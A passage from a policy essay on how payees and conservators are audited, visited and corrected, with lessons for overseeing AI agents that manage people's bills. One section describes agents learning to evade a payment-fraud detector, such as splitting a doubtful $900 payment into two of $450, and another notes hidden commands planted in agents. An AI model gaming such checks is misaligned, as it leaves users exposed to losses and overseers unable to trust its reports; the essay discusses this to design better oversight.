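The records are also lopsided. The Council found an explanation for the misuse in 172 files, and in 90 of them the payee was collecting money for someone no longer in their care, typically a child who had moved from one parent to the other. The second parent has a strong reason to complain, while a nursing home resident without visitors may have nobody to complain for her. A statistical model trained on these files might therefore detect custody disputes well but miss most other kinds of misuse.

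### Random samples that found nothing

A random sample avoids that bias because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. SSA's Office of the Inspector General occasionally examined samples of about 250 payees and apparently never found any misuse. For its *Nation-wide Review of Individual Representative Payees for the Social Security Administration* (2005), staff visited 275 payees who looked after 359 people. They confirmed that all 359 existed and concluded that 356 had adequate food, clothing and shelter.

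This was a weak test for theft, because a man can feed and house his brother properly and still keep $100 a month of his brother's benefits. The sample was also too small. If a share *p* of payees misuse money, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a misuse rate of 0.2% and 275 checks, even perfect auditors would have had a 58% chance of finding nobody.

The same formula gives the number of checks an auditor needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case:

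| Share of accounts with misuse | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 21% | 13 |

Even if the checks caught every case of misuse, finding none among 275 payees would rule out only misuse rates above about 1.1%. The inspector general was sampling from 4.3 million payees, so as many as 47,000 could have been misusing money and the checks could still plausibly have found none.

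Small random samples work much better for common problems. The same review found eight payees who handed the whole benefit to the owner or somebody else and took no part in managing it. From those eight, the inspector general estimated that about 125,000 payees nationwide did the same. SSA decided that some of the owners could manage their own money and began paying them directly.

### Re-interviewing the riskiest payees

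The Council tried to find a group in which misuse was more common. It chose 15 traits from SSA's records that seemed to go with misuse and gave each payee one point per trait:

- **Distance from the owner:** the payee is not a relative, lives elsewhere, or lives in a different postal area.
- **Contact details:** the payee has moved at least three times in two years, has no phone number on file, or uses a separate mailing address.
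- **Income:** the payee receives welfare, receives Social Security benefits, is self-employed, or has income from something other than a job.
- **History:** the payee has a felony conviction, has been in prison, or has lost the role of payee at least twice.
- **Other traits:** the payee is under 50, or serves four or more people.

None of these is much use alone. In SSA's records, 6.2% of known misusers had a felony conviction, compared with 2.4% of other payees. SSA would have had to investigate about 346,000 payees with convictions to find roughly 710 known misusers, or one in every 490 payees investigated, and it would have missed the other 94% of known misusers.

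The Council scored more than 5,000 payees and picked 288 with high scores. It could not afford to interview them all, so it chose 99 in six states. SSA sent each one a certified letter stating that the interview was mandatory and listing the documents to bring. A financial expert and a social scientist together questioned each payee, and the Council then reviewed their report and classified the case.

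Four of the 99 payees could not be found and 19 didn't turn up. Of the remaining 76, the Council decided that 16 had misused money and 43 had not. It was uncertain about 17, often because they had no proper records. The results varied greatly by type of payee:

| Type of payee | Interviewed | Misuse | Uncertain | No misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by a court | 36 | 2 (6%) | 7 | 27 |
| Runs a group home | 17 | 7 (41%) | 4 | 6 |
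| Other | 23 | 7 (30%) | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 16 (21%) | 17 | 43 |

Court-appointed payees made up almost half the group but few of the misusers. A professional guardian is usually unrelated to the owner, lives somewhere else and has several clients, so he gets points for normal features of his job. The Council suggested leaving court-appointed payees out of future checks. Without them, the share of misusers rises to 14 in 40, or 35%. Still, one court-appointed lawyer admitted taking $600 from an account for himself. He said the balance was above SSA's limit and the state would otherwise have taken the money.

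Some of the misuse was less selfish. One woman cared for three elderly people in her home and pooled their benefits. She spent the money on food, medicine, a weekly restaurant dinner and the upkeep of her own car, and kept no records. The Council classified this as misuse, though the money supported the whole household, including her.

The misuse rate among the 99 depends heavily on the 23 missing payees. Ignoring the uncertain cases, it would be 16% if all 23 were honest and 39% if all were misusers. Some of the missing payees may have been unable to take time off work, and some may have known from experience that SSA would not penalise them for staying away. Missing responses also limited another review, in which the SSA Office of the Inspector General checked on 180 people whose payees lived in a distant state. It had concerns about only two, but could not reach a conclusion about 41 because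 people refused to take part or could not be contacted.

The Council estimated that more than 40,000 payees nationwide had many of the 15 traits. Investigators would probably find about 7,000 misusers among them and another 7,000 doubtful cases. The 7,000 misusers were about 0.2% of the 3.5 million payees the Council was studying, twenty times SSA's figure.

The 0.2% is a rough estimate and probably too low. It is based on 16 cases and counts no misusers outside the high-scoring group. The re-interviews also left out mothers of young children, who were the largest group of known misusers. The Council warned against using the 76 interviews to calculate a rate for all payees. The study is more useful for deciding which payees to check. In the high-scoring group, 13 checks offered the same chance of finding a misuser as 1,500 random checks would at a rate of 0.2%.

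### Red flags in conservators' accounts

Several of the Council's traits count against people for being poor or moving often. Courts have more detailed accounts than SSA does, so they can look at what the manager did with the money instead. The National Center for State Courts' *Accounting Red Flags* lists warning signs for court reviewers. The table gives the main ones, with an innocent explanation for each and a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

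| Red flag | Possible innocent explanation | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Late accounts, or accounts that don't balance | The conservator struggles with paperwork | Gaps in the log, or totals that differ from the bank's |
| Cheques made out to "cash", or unexplained cash withdrawals | Pocket money for the owner | Purchases of gift cards |
| Large or repeated payments to the conservator | Repayment of money the conservator spent on the owner | Rising charges from the provider |
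| Spending that doesn't fit the owner's life, such as a car for someone who doesn't drive | A relative uses the car to take her to the doctor | A second phone contract |
| No spending on things she needs, such as clothes or insurance | A relative pays for them | A regular bill that the agent has stopped paying |
| Savings that fall quickly | A plan to qualify for Medicaid, the public health programme for people with little money | A balance that falls, or stops growing, after the agent takes over |

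The Center adds that two of its other signs would probably emerge only through a complaint: a conservator who seems to be living more expensively, and purchases missing from the owner's home.

The accounting software used by Minnesota's auditors originally came with automatic red flags based on expert opinion and anecdotes. Boyko and colleagues report that the auditors did not find these flags valuable and did not consult them. They relied instead on patterns they had learned to watch for, such as heavy spending on shopping or restaurants.

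### Trying to predict losses in Minnesota

Boyko and colleagues then tried to derive better flags from data. They had 1,302 audits from the first 17 months of Minnesota's new accounting system, with nearly 300 fields on spending, income, property and the people involved. About 8% of the audits had raised a concern about loss or misuse, and they wanted to predict which ones.

They reduced the data to more than 60 possible predictors, and then to 12. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. It caught 42 of the 53 serious cases in the test half, or 79%. That figure probably overstates how well the network would do on new audits, because they tried 12 versions and chose the one that did best on the test half.

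The courts needed something simple enough to build into their software, so the team used a further analysis to produce ten indicators. These covered round-number transactions, the number of bank accounts, the conservator's fees, and spending on vehicles, transport, groceries, clothing, restaurants, hobbies and other household items. Some applied only under certain conditions, such as when the owner lived in a care home.

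In October 2017 the team tested the ten indicators on 680 new audits and found that they did not single out the serious cases. Accounts with more bookkeeping problems tended to trigger more indicators, but those with several accounting errors and no sign of loss triggered the most on average. The indicators were useful for finding messy accounts but not for distinguishing theft from disorganisation. Boyko and colleagues recommended against building them into the software.

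They gave several reasons for the failure:

- Conservators typed in the data themselves, made mistakes and used the categories differently.
- Important facts were often missing, including the owner's age.
- The data came from the system's first months, when conservators were still getting used to it, and included no earlier years for comparison.
- The team had little experience with this kind of analysis, and found it hard to turn a complex model into simple rules.

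They also suspected that they had been wrong to compare each account with other people's accounts, because one conservator might enter Social Security income every month and another once a year. Comparing an account with its own past would avoid this problem. It would also suit the retired woman, whose bills are much the same from month to month. A phone bill of $240 is unremarkable among thousands of customers but obviously odd for someone who has always paid $150.

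An AI agent's records should have fewer of these data problems, but it would still be hard to get enough confirmed examples of serious losses to learn from. Minnesota's team had only about a hundred.

### SSA's statistical model

SSA has used a predictive model since 2012 to choose which small organisations to review. GAO's *Social Security Benefits* (2019) describes how it works. For each pair of payee and beneficiary, the model estimates the chance of misuse from facts such as how long the payee has served and whether the beneficiary received a large lump sum. SSA then ranks the organisations and reviews as many of the riskiest as its resources allow. In fiscal 2018 it reviewed about 6% of organisations with fewer than 50 beneficiaries.

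Lump sums are worth watching. They often consist of months of back payments, so a payee who is used to handling $500 may suddenly have $50,000. The Council looked at 100 beneficiaries who had received large sums and found many examples of inappropriate spending, although SSA had not labelled any of their payees as misusers.

GAO could not establish how well the model worked. SSA had kept only a few pages about its design, and the people who built it had left. They had developed it from 5,300 misuse cases, from years when staff did not record misuse reliably. Between 2012 and 2016 SSA confirmed only 31 more cases among small organisations, 13 of them in the first year. Officials told GAO they had too few new cases to rebuild the model and believed it was working well. They could not have known that, because SSA would also have found few cases if the model had selected the wrong organisations.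 SSA agreed to set a date for reviewing the model and to document the next version.

SSA's figures for fiscal 2024 allow a rough comparison of three ways of choosing payees to review:

| Reason for the review | Reviews | New misuse investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allegation or a warning event (targeted review) | 344 | 21 | 6.1% |
| A high score from a statistical model (predictive-model review) | 2,400 | 23 | 1.0% |
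| A regular schedule (periodic review) | 1,194 | 10 | 0.8% |

Some of these 54 investigations will have cleared the payee, and reviewers who already have an allegation may be quicker to ask for an investigation. Still, targeted reviews led to about one investigation per 16 visits, compared with one per 104 for reviews the model selected and one per 119 for scheduled reviews. At a rough average of $6,200 per review, targeted reviews cost about $100,000 per investigation, and reviews the model selected cost about $650,000.

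The model seems barely better than periodic reviews at finding payees to investigate. The 2,400 reviews it selected led to 23 investigations, compared with about 20 expected at the periodic rate, a difference that could easily be chance. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the model, which chooses among smaller payees. Periodic reviews cover payees that charge fees or have many clients, so one visit may cover dozens of people's money. SSA could test the model properly by also reviewing a random sample of the smaller payees.

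SSA also should not do only targeted reviews, because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it, which took about ten years in Weston's case.

### A hundred thousand AI-managed accounts

Suppose a provider's agents manage 100,000 accounts, and money is being misused in 0.2% of them, the Council's rate for payees. Nobody knows the true rate for AI agents. Suppose also that the provider's detector flags 79% of the bad accounts, as Minnesota's neural network did in testing, and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

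The detector flags 158 of the 200 bad accounts and misses 42. It also flags 9,980 of the 99,800 good accounts. Of the 10,138 flagged accounts, 158, or one in 64, have a real problem. That is much better than random checking, which would find a problem in only one account in 500. But auditing all the flagged accounts at Minnesota's pace would take about 55 human auditors a year.

Most of the flags are false because good accounts are so much more common than bad ones. In Minnesota, where auditors had concerns about 8% of accounts, the same detector would be right about 40% of the time. With a rate as low as 0.2%, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few bad accounts:

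| False alarm rate | Accounts flagged | Real cases among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,138 | 158 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1,156 | 158 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 258 | 158 | 61% |

The table's figures are optimistic, since a stricter detector usually misses more real cases. A second automatic check may be more practical. Software could fetch the original bill from the company for each flagged payment and compare the two. If that check kept 90% of the real cases and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 640 accounts would remain, and 142 of them would be real. This would work only if the two checks made different mistakes, because the second would add nothing if both relied on the same forged invoice.

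An auditor able to do 1,000 human reviews a year might spend 640 on these accounts and 300 on accounts picked at random, and keep the other 60 for complaints and warning events. A large deposit would count as a warning event, as a lump sum does for payees. The random reviews would probably find very little, but they are meant to show whether the detector is missing a problem that affects more than about 1% of users.

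### When every copy makes the same mistake

This arithmetic assumes that accounts go wrong independently, as they do under separate payees, but accounts managed by copies of one model don't. If an agent mistakes reminder emails for new bills, it will overpay for nearly every user who gets such emails. After a change of model, the share of bad accounts could go from close to zero one week to 5% the next.

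SSA's model has a small version of this problem. GAO noted that a payee who defrauds one beneficiary may be defrauding all their beneficiaries in the same way, and that SSA had not documented whether the model accounted for this. Separate payees can also coordinate. The Council found a family whose members ran several group homes, applied to different SSA offices and met regularly to agree on fees. It classified their cases as misuse.

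Shared mistakes are easier to find in one respect, because about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 5% of accounts. But a clean result applies only to the version of the model that the auditor checked, so auditors should take a new sample whenever the model changes, and a separate one for each model if the provider uses several.

A detector that looks for unusual accounts can also miss mistakes that all copies of an agent make. If every copy chooses the more expensive phone contract, that contract becomes normal. The detector would need an outside comparison, such as what each user paid before the agent took over, or what the customers of other providers pay.

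A flaw is hardest to find when it has rarely been used. A hidden command might work on all 100,000 agents, but if a fraudster has sent it to only 20 of them, random checks will almost certainly miss it. The auditor has to send the agents test invoices to find it.

### Agents that learn to avoid flags

People adapt to checks they know about, as payees did with SSA's annual form. A conservator who knew that round numbers looked suspicious could write a cheque for $498.60 instead of $500. SSA treats its method of ranking payees as sensitive, so GAO left the method out of its report.

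An AI agent could adapt to the detector without anyone intending it. Developers improve models partly by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the results and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent scores higher when its accounts raise no flags, it can raise its score by paying bills correctly or by making bad payments that the detector misses, such as a doubtful $900 payment split into two of $450. A provider could produce the same effect by testing five versions of its agent and releasing the one with the fewest flags.

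The simplest protection is to avoid using the detector's flags in training or in choosing between versions. The drawback is that developers would want to correct the flagged mistakes. As a compromise, an outside auditor could run the detector and tell the provider only about bad payments that a person has confirmed, without revealing the rule used to flag them. The auditor should still document those rules for its successors, or nobody will be able to judge the detector later, as happened with SSA's model.

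The auditor can use the random reviews to tell whether an agent has learned to evade the detector. If flags fall by half but the random reviews find as many bad payments as before, the agent has probably become better at avoiding flags without handling money any better. With 300 random reviews a year, though, the auditor would see this only for fairly common mistakes.

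## Hearing from the owner of the money

Software that looks for odd payments can only find harm that shows up in payments. It would not have found the people Linda Weston locked up, or revealed how few of the clothes recorded in April Parks's accounts reached Weinstock. To find such harm, somebody has to ask the owner of the money, and sometimes visit her home.

### How a payee review works

Since the 2018 law, the 57 Protection and Advocacy agencies have made these visits for SSA. SSA chooses which payees to review and which of their beneficiaries the reviewer will interview, so a payee can't select only its most satisfied clients. An agency can also propose a review, subject to SSA's approval. *Strengthening Protections for Social Security Beneficiaries* (2020), a presentation from the National Disability Rights Network, the association that trains the agencies, lists among the agencies'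 tasks making sure that payees understand their duties and dealing with poor practices immediately.

The reviewer interviews the payee and goes through the financial records. The Social Security Administration's *Representative Payee Site Reviews conducted by Protection and Advocacy System* tells payees to expect requests for budgets, ledgers, bank statements, cancelled cheques, receipts, bills and rental agreements. The reviewer then interviews each selected beneficiary at home, and talks to any legal guardian and other people who know the situation. The payee may have to correct any problem to keep the job.

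The interviews are most useful when the reviewer compares them. SSA's own staff sometimes evaluate payees with a form that has separate parts for the payee and the beneficiary. If their answers differ and someone else looks after the beneficiary, staff interview that person too, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSA-624-F5 Face-To-Face Interview* (2001). Staff can then check a payee's claim, such as buying the beneficiary new shoes every winter, against two other people's accounts.

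One weakness is that the payee knows the reviewer is coming. Disability Rights Ohio's *Representative Payee Program* says the first step is to phone the payee and make an appointment. That gives the payee time to fill the fridge and tell the beneficiary what to say. Staff instructions from the Social Security Administration (2025) suggest visiting the beneficiary's home unannounced in questionable situations. It would make sense to schedule the records review, which takes preparation, but to visit some homes without warning.

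### What the reviewers found

In the 2023–24 programme year the agencies resumed in-person interviews. They conducted 3,745 interviews with payees and 18,680 with beneficiaries, guardians and others, according to the National Disability Rights Network's *Representative Payee Review Program*. The payees they reviewed served 222,862 beneficiaries, so the agencies interviewed at most one in twelve of them. Nationwide, they interviewed about one payee in 1,500.

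In fiscal 2024, SSA recorded 80 referrals for immediate threats to someone's health or safety, 21 for possible exploitation and 2,012 for other needs. The first two kinds together came to about one referral for every 40 reviews. The reviews led to only 54 new misuse investigations, so they found urgent dangers more often than suspected misuse. The network counted 353 "red flag" referrals, a broader category that includes public health concerns. Reviewers made 56 referrals to adult or child protective services and four to emergency services.

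One review involved a large social services provider that did not keep in regular contact with its beneficiaries. The reviewer found people with poor heating in winter, expensive utility bills and too little food, and some who needed glasses. The provider's records might well have shown every heating bill paid on time, but even a high bill doesn't show whether the house is warm.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General had data on 5,276 completed reviews from fiscal 2019 to 2021, and reviewers had noted a deficiency in 4,241 of them, or 80%. But a deficiency can be as minor as a wrongly titled bank account, so the figure is poor evidence of how many people were suffering. SSA's data for those years, which included the pandemic, listed 18,481 reviews and educational visits, of which 8,235 were cancelled.

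An interview can't settle everything either. In the National Research Council's survey, 39% of the beneficiaries who said their need for food was met only some or none of the time had gone without food in the past year. Their answers were fairly consistent, but when the Council looked closely at 37 people with various unmet needs, it could not tell whether their payees had misused any money. Some people go hungry because the benefit is too small, so a reviewer who hears that someone is hungry still needs the bank statements to find out why.

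### Complaints and their limits

A complaint costs much less than a visit, and SSA has long relied on beneficiaries and their relatives to report bad payees. The National Research Council concluded that this was "not a reliable or efficient primary strategy for detecting misuse", mainly because of what happened after someone complained. Many complaints came from relatives who wanted to be the payee themselves. SSA's staff had few rules for handling these complaints, had no training in social work and did not think it was their job to sort out family quarrels, so they often just changed the payee.

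Many owners never complain. A young child doesn't know what her benefits are for. The men in Iowa depended on Henry's Turkey Service for their jobs, housing and benefits, and could have lost all three by complaining. Others are content with a manager who is cheating them. Almost 95% of the beneficiaries in the Council's survey were satisfied with their payees, and most probably had good reason to be. But the people who got worse deals from a weaker AI model in Anthropic's market experiment were satisfied too.

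On the other hand, reviews that SSA starts because of an allegation or a warning event lead to far more misuse investigations per visit than its other reviews. This is compatible with the Council's conclusion, because a complaint is good evidence that something may be wrong even though silence is very weak evidence that all is well. An overseer should therefore follow up every specific complaint and also visit some people who have never complained.

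Courts have similar gaps. The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* found that most courts, but not all, had clear procedures for complaints about guardians and conservators. The owner's lawyer from the original hearing seldom stayed on the case afterwards, so an owner who wants to complain may have nobody to help her.

### Court visitors and copies for relatives

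The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, the 2017 model law, gives judges a way to check on an owner who doesn't complain. Under Maine's version, *Conservator's report and accounting; monitoring*, a judge may appoint a "visitor" to review the conservator's report, interview the owner or the conservator, and investigate anything else the judge specifies. Minnesota's judges have a similar power.

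The judge doesn't have to use it, and the Center's survey found that visits after the appointment of a guardian were not common. Money is one obstacle. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, once coordinated a programme of trained volunteers who served as what the National Center for State Courts calls the court's "eyes and ears".

Courts can also save visits for the cases that seem to need them. The National Center for State Courts' *Monitoring Conservatorships* describes a scheme with three risk levels, based on work in Maricopa County, Arizona. Low-risk owners get a phone interview every two years, moderate-risk owners get a visit every year, and high-risk cases get a combination of measures that can include a forensic investigation. The Center warns that nobody has a statistically validated tool for sorting cases into these levels, so a court may well rate someone like Weinstock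 low-risk and schedule only a phone interview every two years.

Under the model law, the owner and anyone the court has named as entitled to notice also get a copy of the conservator's report. The Center recommends sending accounts to relatives so that they can raise concerns. A son who knows that his mother gave up driving years ago can spot a suspicious car purchase in her accounts much more easily than an auditor can.

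People who are sent a report may not read it. *Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024) lets people entitled to copies tell the court to stop sending them. In the text published by the Washington State Legislature (2023), once a judge approves a conservator's final report after a hearing, people who had notice can no longer sue over anything the report adequately disclosed, even if they never read it. This is fair to honest conservators, who would otherwise face claims indefinitely, and the rule at least requires a judge and a hearing.

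A similar rule for AI agents would be a bad rule, though a provider might like it. It would treat a user who doesn't object to an alert as having accepted the payment. Sending an alert costs the provider almost nothing, no judge is involved, and the user took on the agent so that she could stop checking payments.

### Statements and alerts

The user of an AI agent should still hear about her money in words she can follow. Suppose the retired woman has an independent checking service that compares her bank's records with her agent's report. For the January in which the agent overpaid the electricity company and switched her phone contract, the service could send her this:

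- Your account grew by $60. It usually grows by about $300.
- The electricity company received $150 twice. You probably owe it only once.
- Your phone bill was $240 instead of $150, because your agent changed your contract.
- Did anyone do work on your home this month?

Her answer to the last question could expose a false roof invoice, which reconciliation would miss.

A monthly statement is too slow for some problems, so the owner also needs alerts. They should come from her bank, which can hold a payment while she decides. Because fraudsters will imitate these alerts, they should tell her to open the bank's app or call the number on her card, and should never include a link.

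### Whether people read what they approve

Experience with other software suggests that if the agent asked the woman before every payment, to keep her in control, she would soon stop reading the requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied what people did when a phone app asked for access to their data. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

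People don't ignore every warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70% of those about insecure connections. Firefox users clicked through only a third of their insecure-connection warnings. The two browsers had different users as well as different designs, so design may not explain the whole gap.

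Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work for a programmer who has the agent's work on the screen, but the retired woman won't be watching her agent pay the water bill.

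With 15 bills a month, she would get 180 approval requests a year. If one of those payments is wrong, "yes" is the right answer 179 times, which is excellent training in not reading. If the bank asks only about unusual payments, she might get a dozen requests a year, and one in twelve would matter. The bank could divide them up like this:

| Event | What she receives | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
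| A listed company sends its usual bill | A line in the monthly statement | Pays it |
| The agent tries to pay the same bill twice | An alert the same day | Holds the second payment |
| A bill is more than 10% above the usual amount | An approval request that shows the bill | Waits for her answer |
| The agent tries to pay a company that is not on her list | An alert, with a copy to her niece | Blocks the payment |
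| Her savings grow much less than usual | A note at the top of the statement | Nothing |

The bank or an auditor can also check whether she reads requests before approving them. If she approves every request within two seconds, her approvals are nearly useless as a safeguard, and nobody should treat them as proof that she accepted the payment. If she has agreed in advance, the auditor could occasionally include a harmless test request that she ought to refuse.

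### A second person and an outside complaint route

The niece can help long before anyone considers a conservatorship. The bank could let her see the date, amount and recipient of each payment without letting her spend anything. American brokers already have to ask customers for the name of a trusted contact, whom the broker may call if it suspects exploitation. A niece who can see the payments might recognise a fake roofer without waiting for such a call.

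Relatives sometimes steal too, as Yohannes Habtemicael's father found out. Read-only access limits what the niece can steal, but she would learn roughly how much money her aunt has and where she spends it. The aunt should therefore choose the niece herself, be able to remove her, and see when she has looked. The niece may also never look, so if she ignores two alerts in a row, the bank could try the next person on a short list.

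Both of them need somewhere to complain other than the agent or its provider. An agent that handles complaints about itself could misreport them as easily as it could misreport a payment. The provider's staff could refund $150, record it as a goodwill gesture and close the case, leaving the same mistake in every other user's agent.

The FTC, which would already register providers under Senator Warner's bill, could be the outside body. It should give every complaint a number, get the logs from the provider and the payment records from the bank, and tell the user what it found. It could also group complaints by model version. One report of a double electricity payment may be a misunderstanding, but 50 in the week after a model change would be a good reason to stop the new version from making payments.

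### If the retired woman loses capacity

All of this assumes that she can understand an alert. Suppose she set up the agent at 70 and develops dementia at 78. Her consent was valid when she gave it, and the agent goes on paying her bills. That keeps her electricity on, but it also means her accounts could look orderly while she is forgetting to eat. Unpaid bills are often among the first signs of dementia that a family notices, and the agent prevents them.

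Her behaviour may give other clues. She might leave alerts unopened, approve requests she used to question, or ask the agent to pay a bill again because she has forgotten that it already did. None of these proves incapacity, since she may be in hospital, on holiday or bored with the alerts. If these signs appear, a person should phone her, and software should not decide on its own that she can no longer manage.

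She could also agree at the start to a regular call, as low-risk owners get in the Maricopa scheme. The caller would ask what the agent does for her, which companies it pays and how she would stop it. As in SSA's test, she would not need to make the payments herself as long as she could direct someone else to. A 15-minute call every two years to each of a million users would take about 70 full-time staff. That is expensive, but much cheaper than auditing a million accounts by hand. A provider could also limit the calls to older users and those whose behaviour has changed.

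If she can't be reached or doesn't understand the questions, the bank should keep paying the eight listed companies their usual amounts. It should refuse new companies, higher limits and transfers from her savings, even if she appears to approve them. The niece should be able to request the same pause, because a mistaken pause does little harm and can be undone in a day. But raising the alarm should not give the niece power to spend the money.

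Somebody will eventually need that power, for example to pay a care home. The woman can prepare while she is well by signing a durable power of attorney, which remains valid after she loses capacity. She can also state in it whether the person she appoints may keep using the agent. If she hasn't prepared, her niece may have to ask a court for a conservatorship and apply to SSA to become her payee. Someone should then visit the woman at home, because payment records can show that the agent bought groceries every week but not whether she ate them.

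## Correcting, removing and repaying

A visitor to the retired woman's home may find an empty fridge, and an auditor may find that her agent paid for the same electricity twice. These findings don't help her until someone orders a correction and checks that it was made. If the manager is dishonest, someone also has to replace him and find the money to repay her. SSA has often failed to finish this work, even after paying reviewers thousands of dollars to find the problem.

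### Findings that nobody followed up

SSA shares the follow-up with the Protection and Advocacy agencies that do the reviews. The agencies deal with wrongly titled bank accounts, late reports and poor record-keeping. They must tell the payee what to change and then check that he has changed it. SSA deals with everything else, including benefits that end up in the payee's own account.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General sampled 30 reviews and found missing or undocumented action in 16. SSA was at fault in 15 of those 16 and an agency in 10, so both were at fault in 9.

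Some of the neglected tasks were simple. One reviewer gave SSA a beneficiary's correct address, but nothing showed that SSA had updated its records. Another warned that a person on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money, might have savings above the programme's limit. SSA apparently never checked, so the person could later be told to repay benefits. A third reviewer found that a payee had no records because the benefits went onto a payment card. The agency recommended a monthly list of expenses, but there was no sign that it asked to see one.

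Someone may have fixed a few of these problems without writing it down. A sample of 30 is also small, so the true share of neglected reviews could be from about 35% to 71%. Of the 4,241 reviews that found problems in fiscal 2019 to 2021, between about 1,500 and 3,000 may have lacked proper follow-up.

The inspector general blamed the agencies' lapses on unclear guidance and training from SSA. SSA did not explain its own lapses, but agreed to make sure that staff and agencies act on reviewers' findings.

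Agreeing to fix something is weak evidence of having fixed it. SSA OIG's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026) lists 183 recommendations that were outstanding in January 2026. SSA had accepted 59 of these and closed them as implemented, but the inspector general decided that it had not carried them out. An AI provider could also close a fault report too early, through optimism as easily as dishonesty, so its records should distinguish "provider reports a fix" from "outside tester confirms the fix".

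### Cases stalled after staff cuts

In October 2025, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Ron Wyden asked the agencies whether cuts at SSA were delaying payee reviews. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), describes reports of significant delays at most of SSA's regional offices. One agency was still waiting for SSA to act on several cases of abuse or neglect that needed immediate action, including one that SSA had not dealt with after five months.

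Both senators are Democrats and blamed the Trump administration's cuts to SSA's staff and regional offices. Their letter does not name the agency or give an average delay. It is good evidence that some urgent cases had stalled, but weak evidence of how long a typical case took.

A case can stall at many points in the review process. The agency drafts a plan for correcting the problem and sends it to the National Disability Rights Network. The network passes the plan to SSA, and the agency sends it to the payee only after SSA approves it. The payee returns evidence of the correction, and the agency's final report goes through the network and SSA again. At the end of September 2021, long before the cuts, 291 finished reviews and visits were waiting for a final check by the network, and 424 were waiting for one by a regional SSA office.

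That process may be tolerable for a wrongly titled account, but it is much too slow for someone in danger. A reviewer who finds such a person should call the police or adult protective services without waiting for SSA. SSA could also let agencies order routine corrections themselves and check a sample afterwards.

The senators sent their questions to all 57 agencies and requested answers by 10 November 2025, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). They asked how many reviews each agency had completed, whether it had met its target, and which serious cases SSA had left unresolved. The answers do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the backlog has shrunk. In June 2026, after complaints about staff cuts and long waits, SSA's commissioner said that things were getting a lot better, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026).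 Shorter waits for people who contact SSA would not show that it was approving payee reviews faster.

SSA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 4th Quarter Office of Audit Work Plan* (2026) scheduled a new audit of the payee programme for July 2026. The audit concerns whether SSA assigned payees properly and sent them the right benefits, not whether SSA acts on bad reviews.

### From a warning letter to prison

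Courts and agencies have a range of responses, from a letter to a prosecution. Most of them have a rough equivalent for AI agents:

| Response | With a human manager | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The court writes to a conservator whose account is late | The checking service reports a payment that doesn't match the bank's record |
| Corrected account | The conservator explains a wrong balance and files again | The provider explains the difference and adds a correction to the log |
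| Hearing | A judge questions the conservator and hears from the owner | An outside complaints body examines the logs and hears from the user |
| Freeze | A judge stops withdrawals during an investigation | The bank blocks everything except the usual bills |
| Repayment | A judge orders the conservator to return the money | The provider refunds every user affected by the same fault |
| Removal | A judge appoints someone else | The bank cancels the agent's access |
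| Prosecution | Prosecutors charge the conservator with theft | Prosecutors charge a person or company that used the agent to steal |

An overseer should not have to go through these steps in order. If savings are leaving the account today, the freeze has to come before the hearing, and the hearing should follow within days in case the manager is innocent. If a daughter has put her father's haircut in the wrong category, a note is enough. Treating her like a thief might make her resign, and the court may have nobody to replace her.

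Removing a manager also leaves work to do, because the dismissed manager may still have the bank cards, the unpaid bills and the only records of what happened. The new manager needs all of these, plus a final account that shows how much money there should be.

Prosecution can punish a thief, but usually only after the money is gone. According to SSA OIG, Jennifer Valley, a payee from Barre, pleaded guilty to stealing more than $100,000 in benefits meant for someone who had died. She did not report the death, collected the benefits from October 2022 to August 2025, and misrepresented how she used them. Her theft lasted nearly three years, much longer than the one-year interval between a payee's reports.

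After a fraud conviction, a court's repayment order does little for the victim if the office responsible for collecting the money loses track of the order. A 2019 audit by SSA OIG found that SSA lacked adequate controls for recording and monitoring court-ordered repayments in fraud cases. SSA then built a tracking tool, but a later audit of 66 of the 1,506 repayment orders from fiscal 2018 to 2023 still found deficiencies, according to Townhall (2026). These audits cover Social Security fraud in general, not only fraud by payees.

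### Keeping a payee who misused money

SSA sometimes keeps a payee after a misuse case. Of the 49 misuse cases it closed in fiscal 2024, it kept the payee in 36 and removed the payee in 13. Some of the 36 may have been cleared. When SSA does find misuse, it may keep the payee only under the conditions it sets for appointing a past misuser, which include repayment or a repayment plan.

There is a reasonable case for this. A mother who spent $400 of her son's benefits on her own car may also be the person who cooks his meals and takes him to the doctor. Replacing her with an organisation that has hundreds of clients would stop her from misspending his benefits again, but the organisation would know much less about what the boy needs. He would still live with his mother, who might resent having to ask a stranger for grocery money.

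Removing a payee can also leave the beneficiary with no money while SSA looks for another. In 2025 the inspector general identified 42 people whose benefits SSA had withheld until it chose a payee and then had not properly paid. They were owed $185,267, an average of about $4,400 each, and the recommendation to pay them was still open in late January 2026. SSA alerts its staff twice a year about withheld benefits, but the inspector general had to ask SSA to include people whose payees had died.

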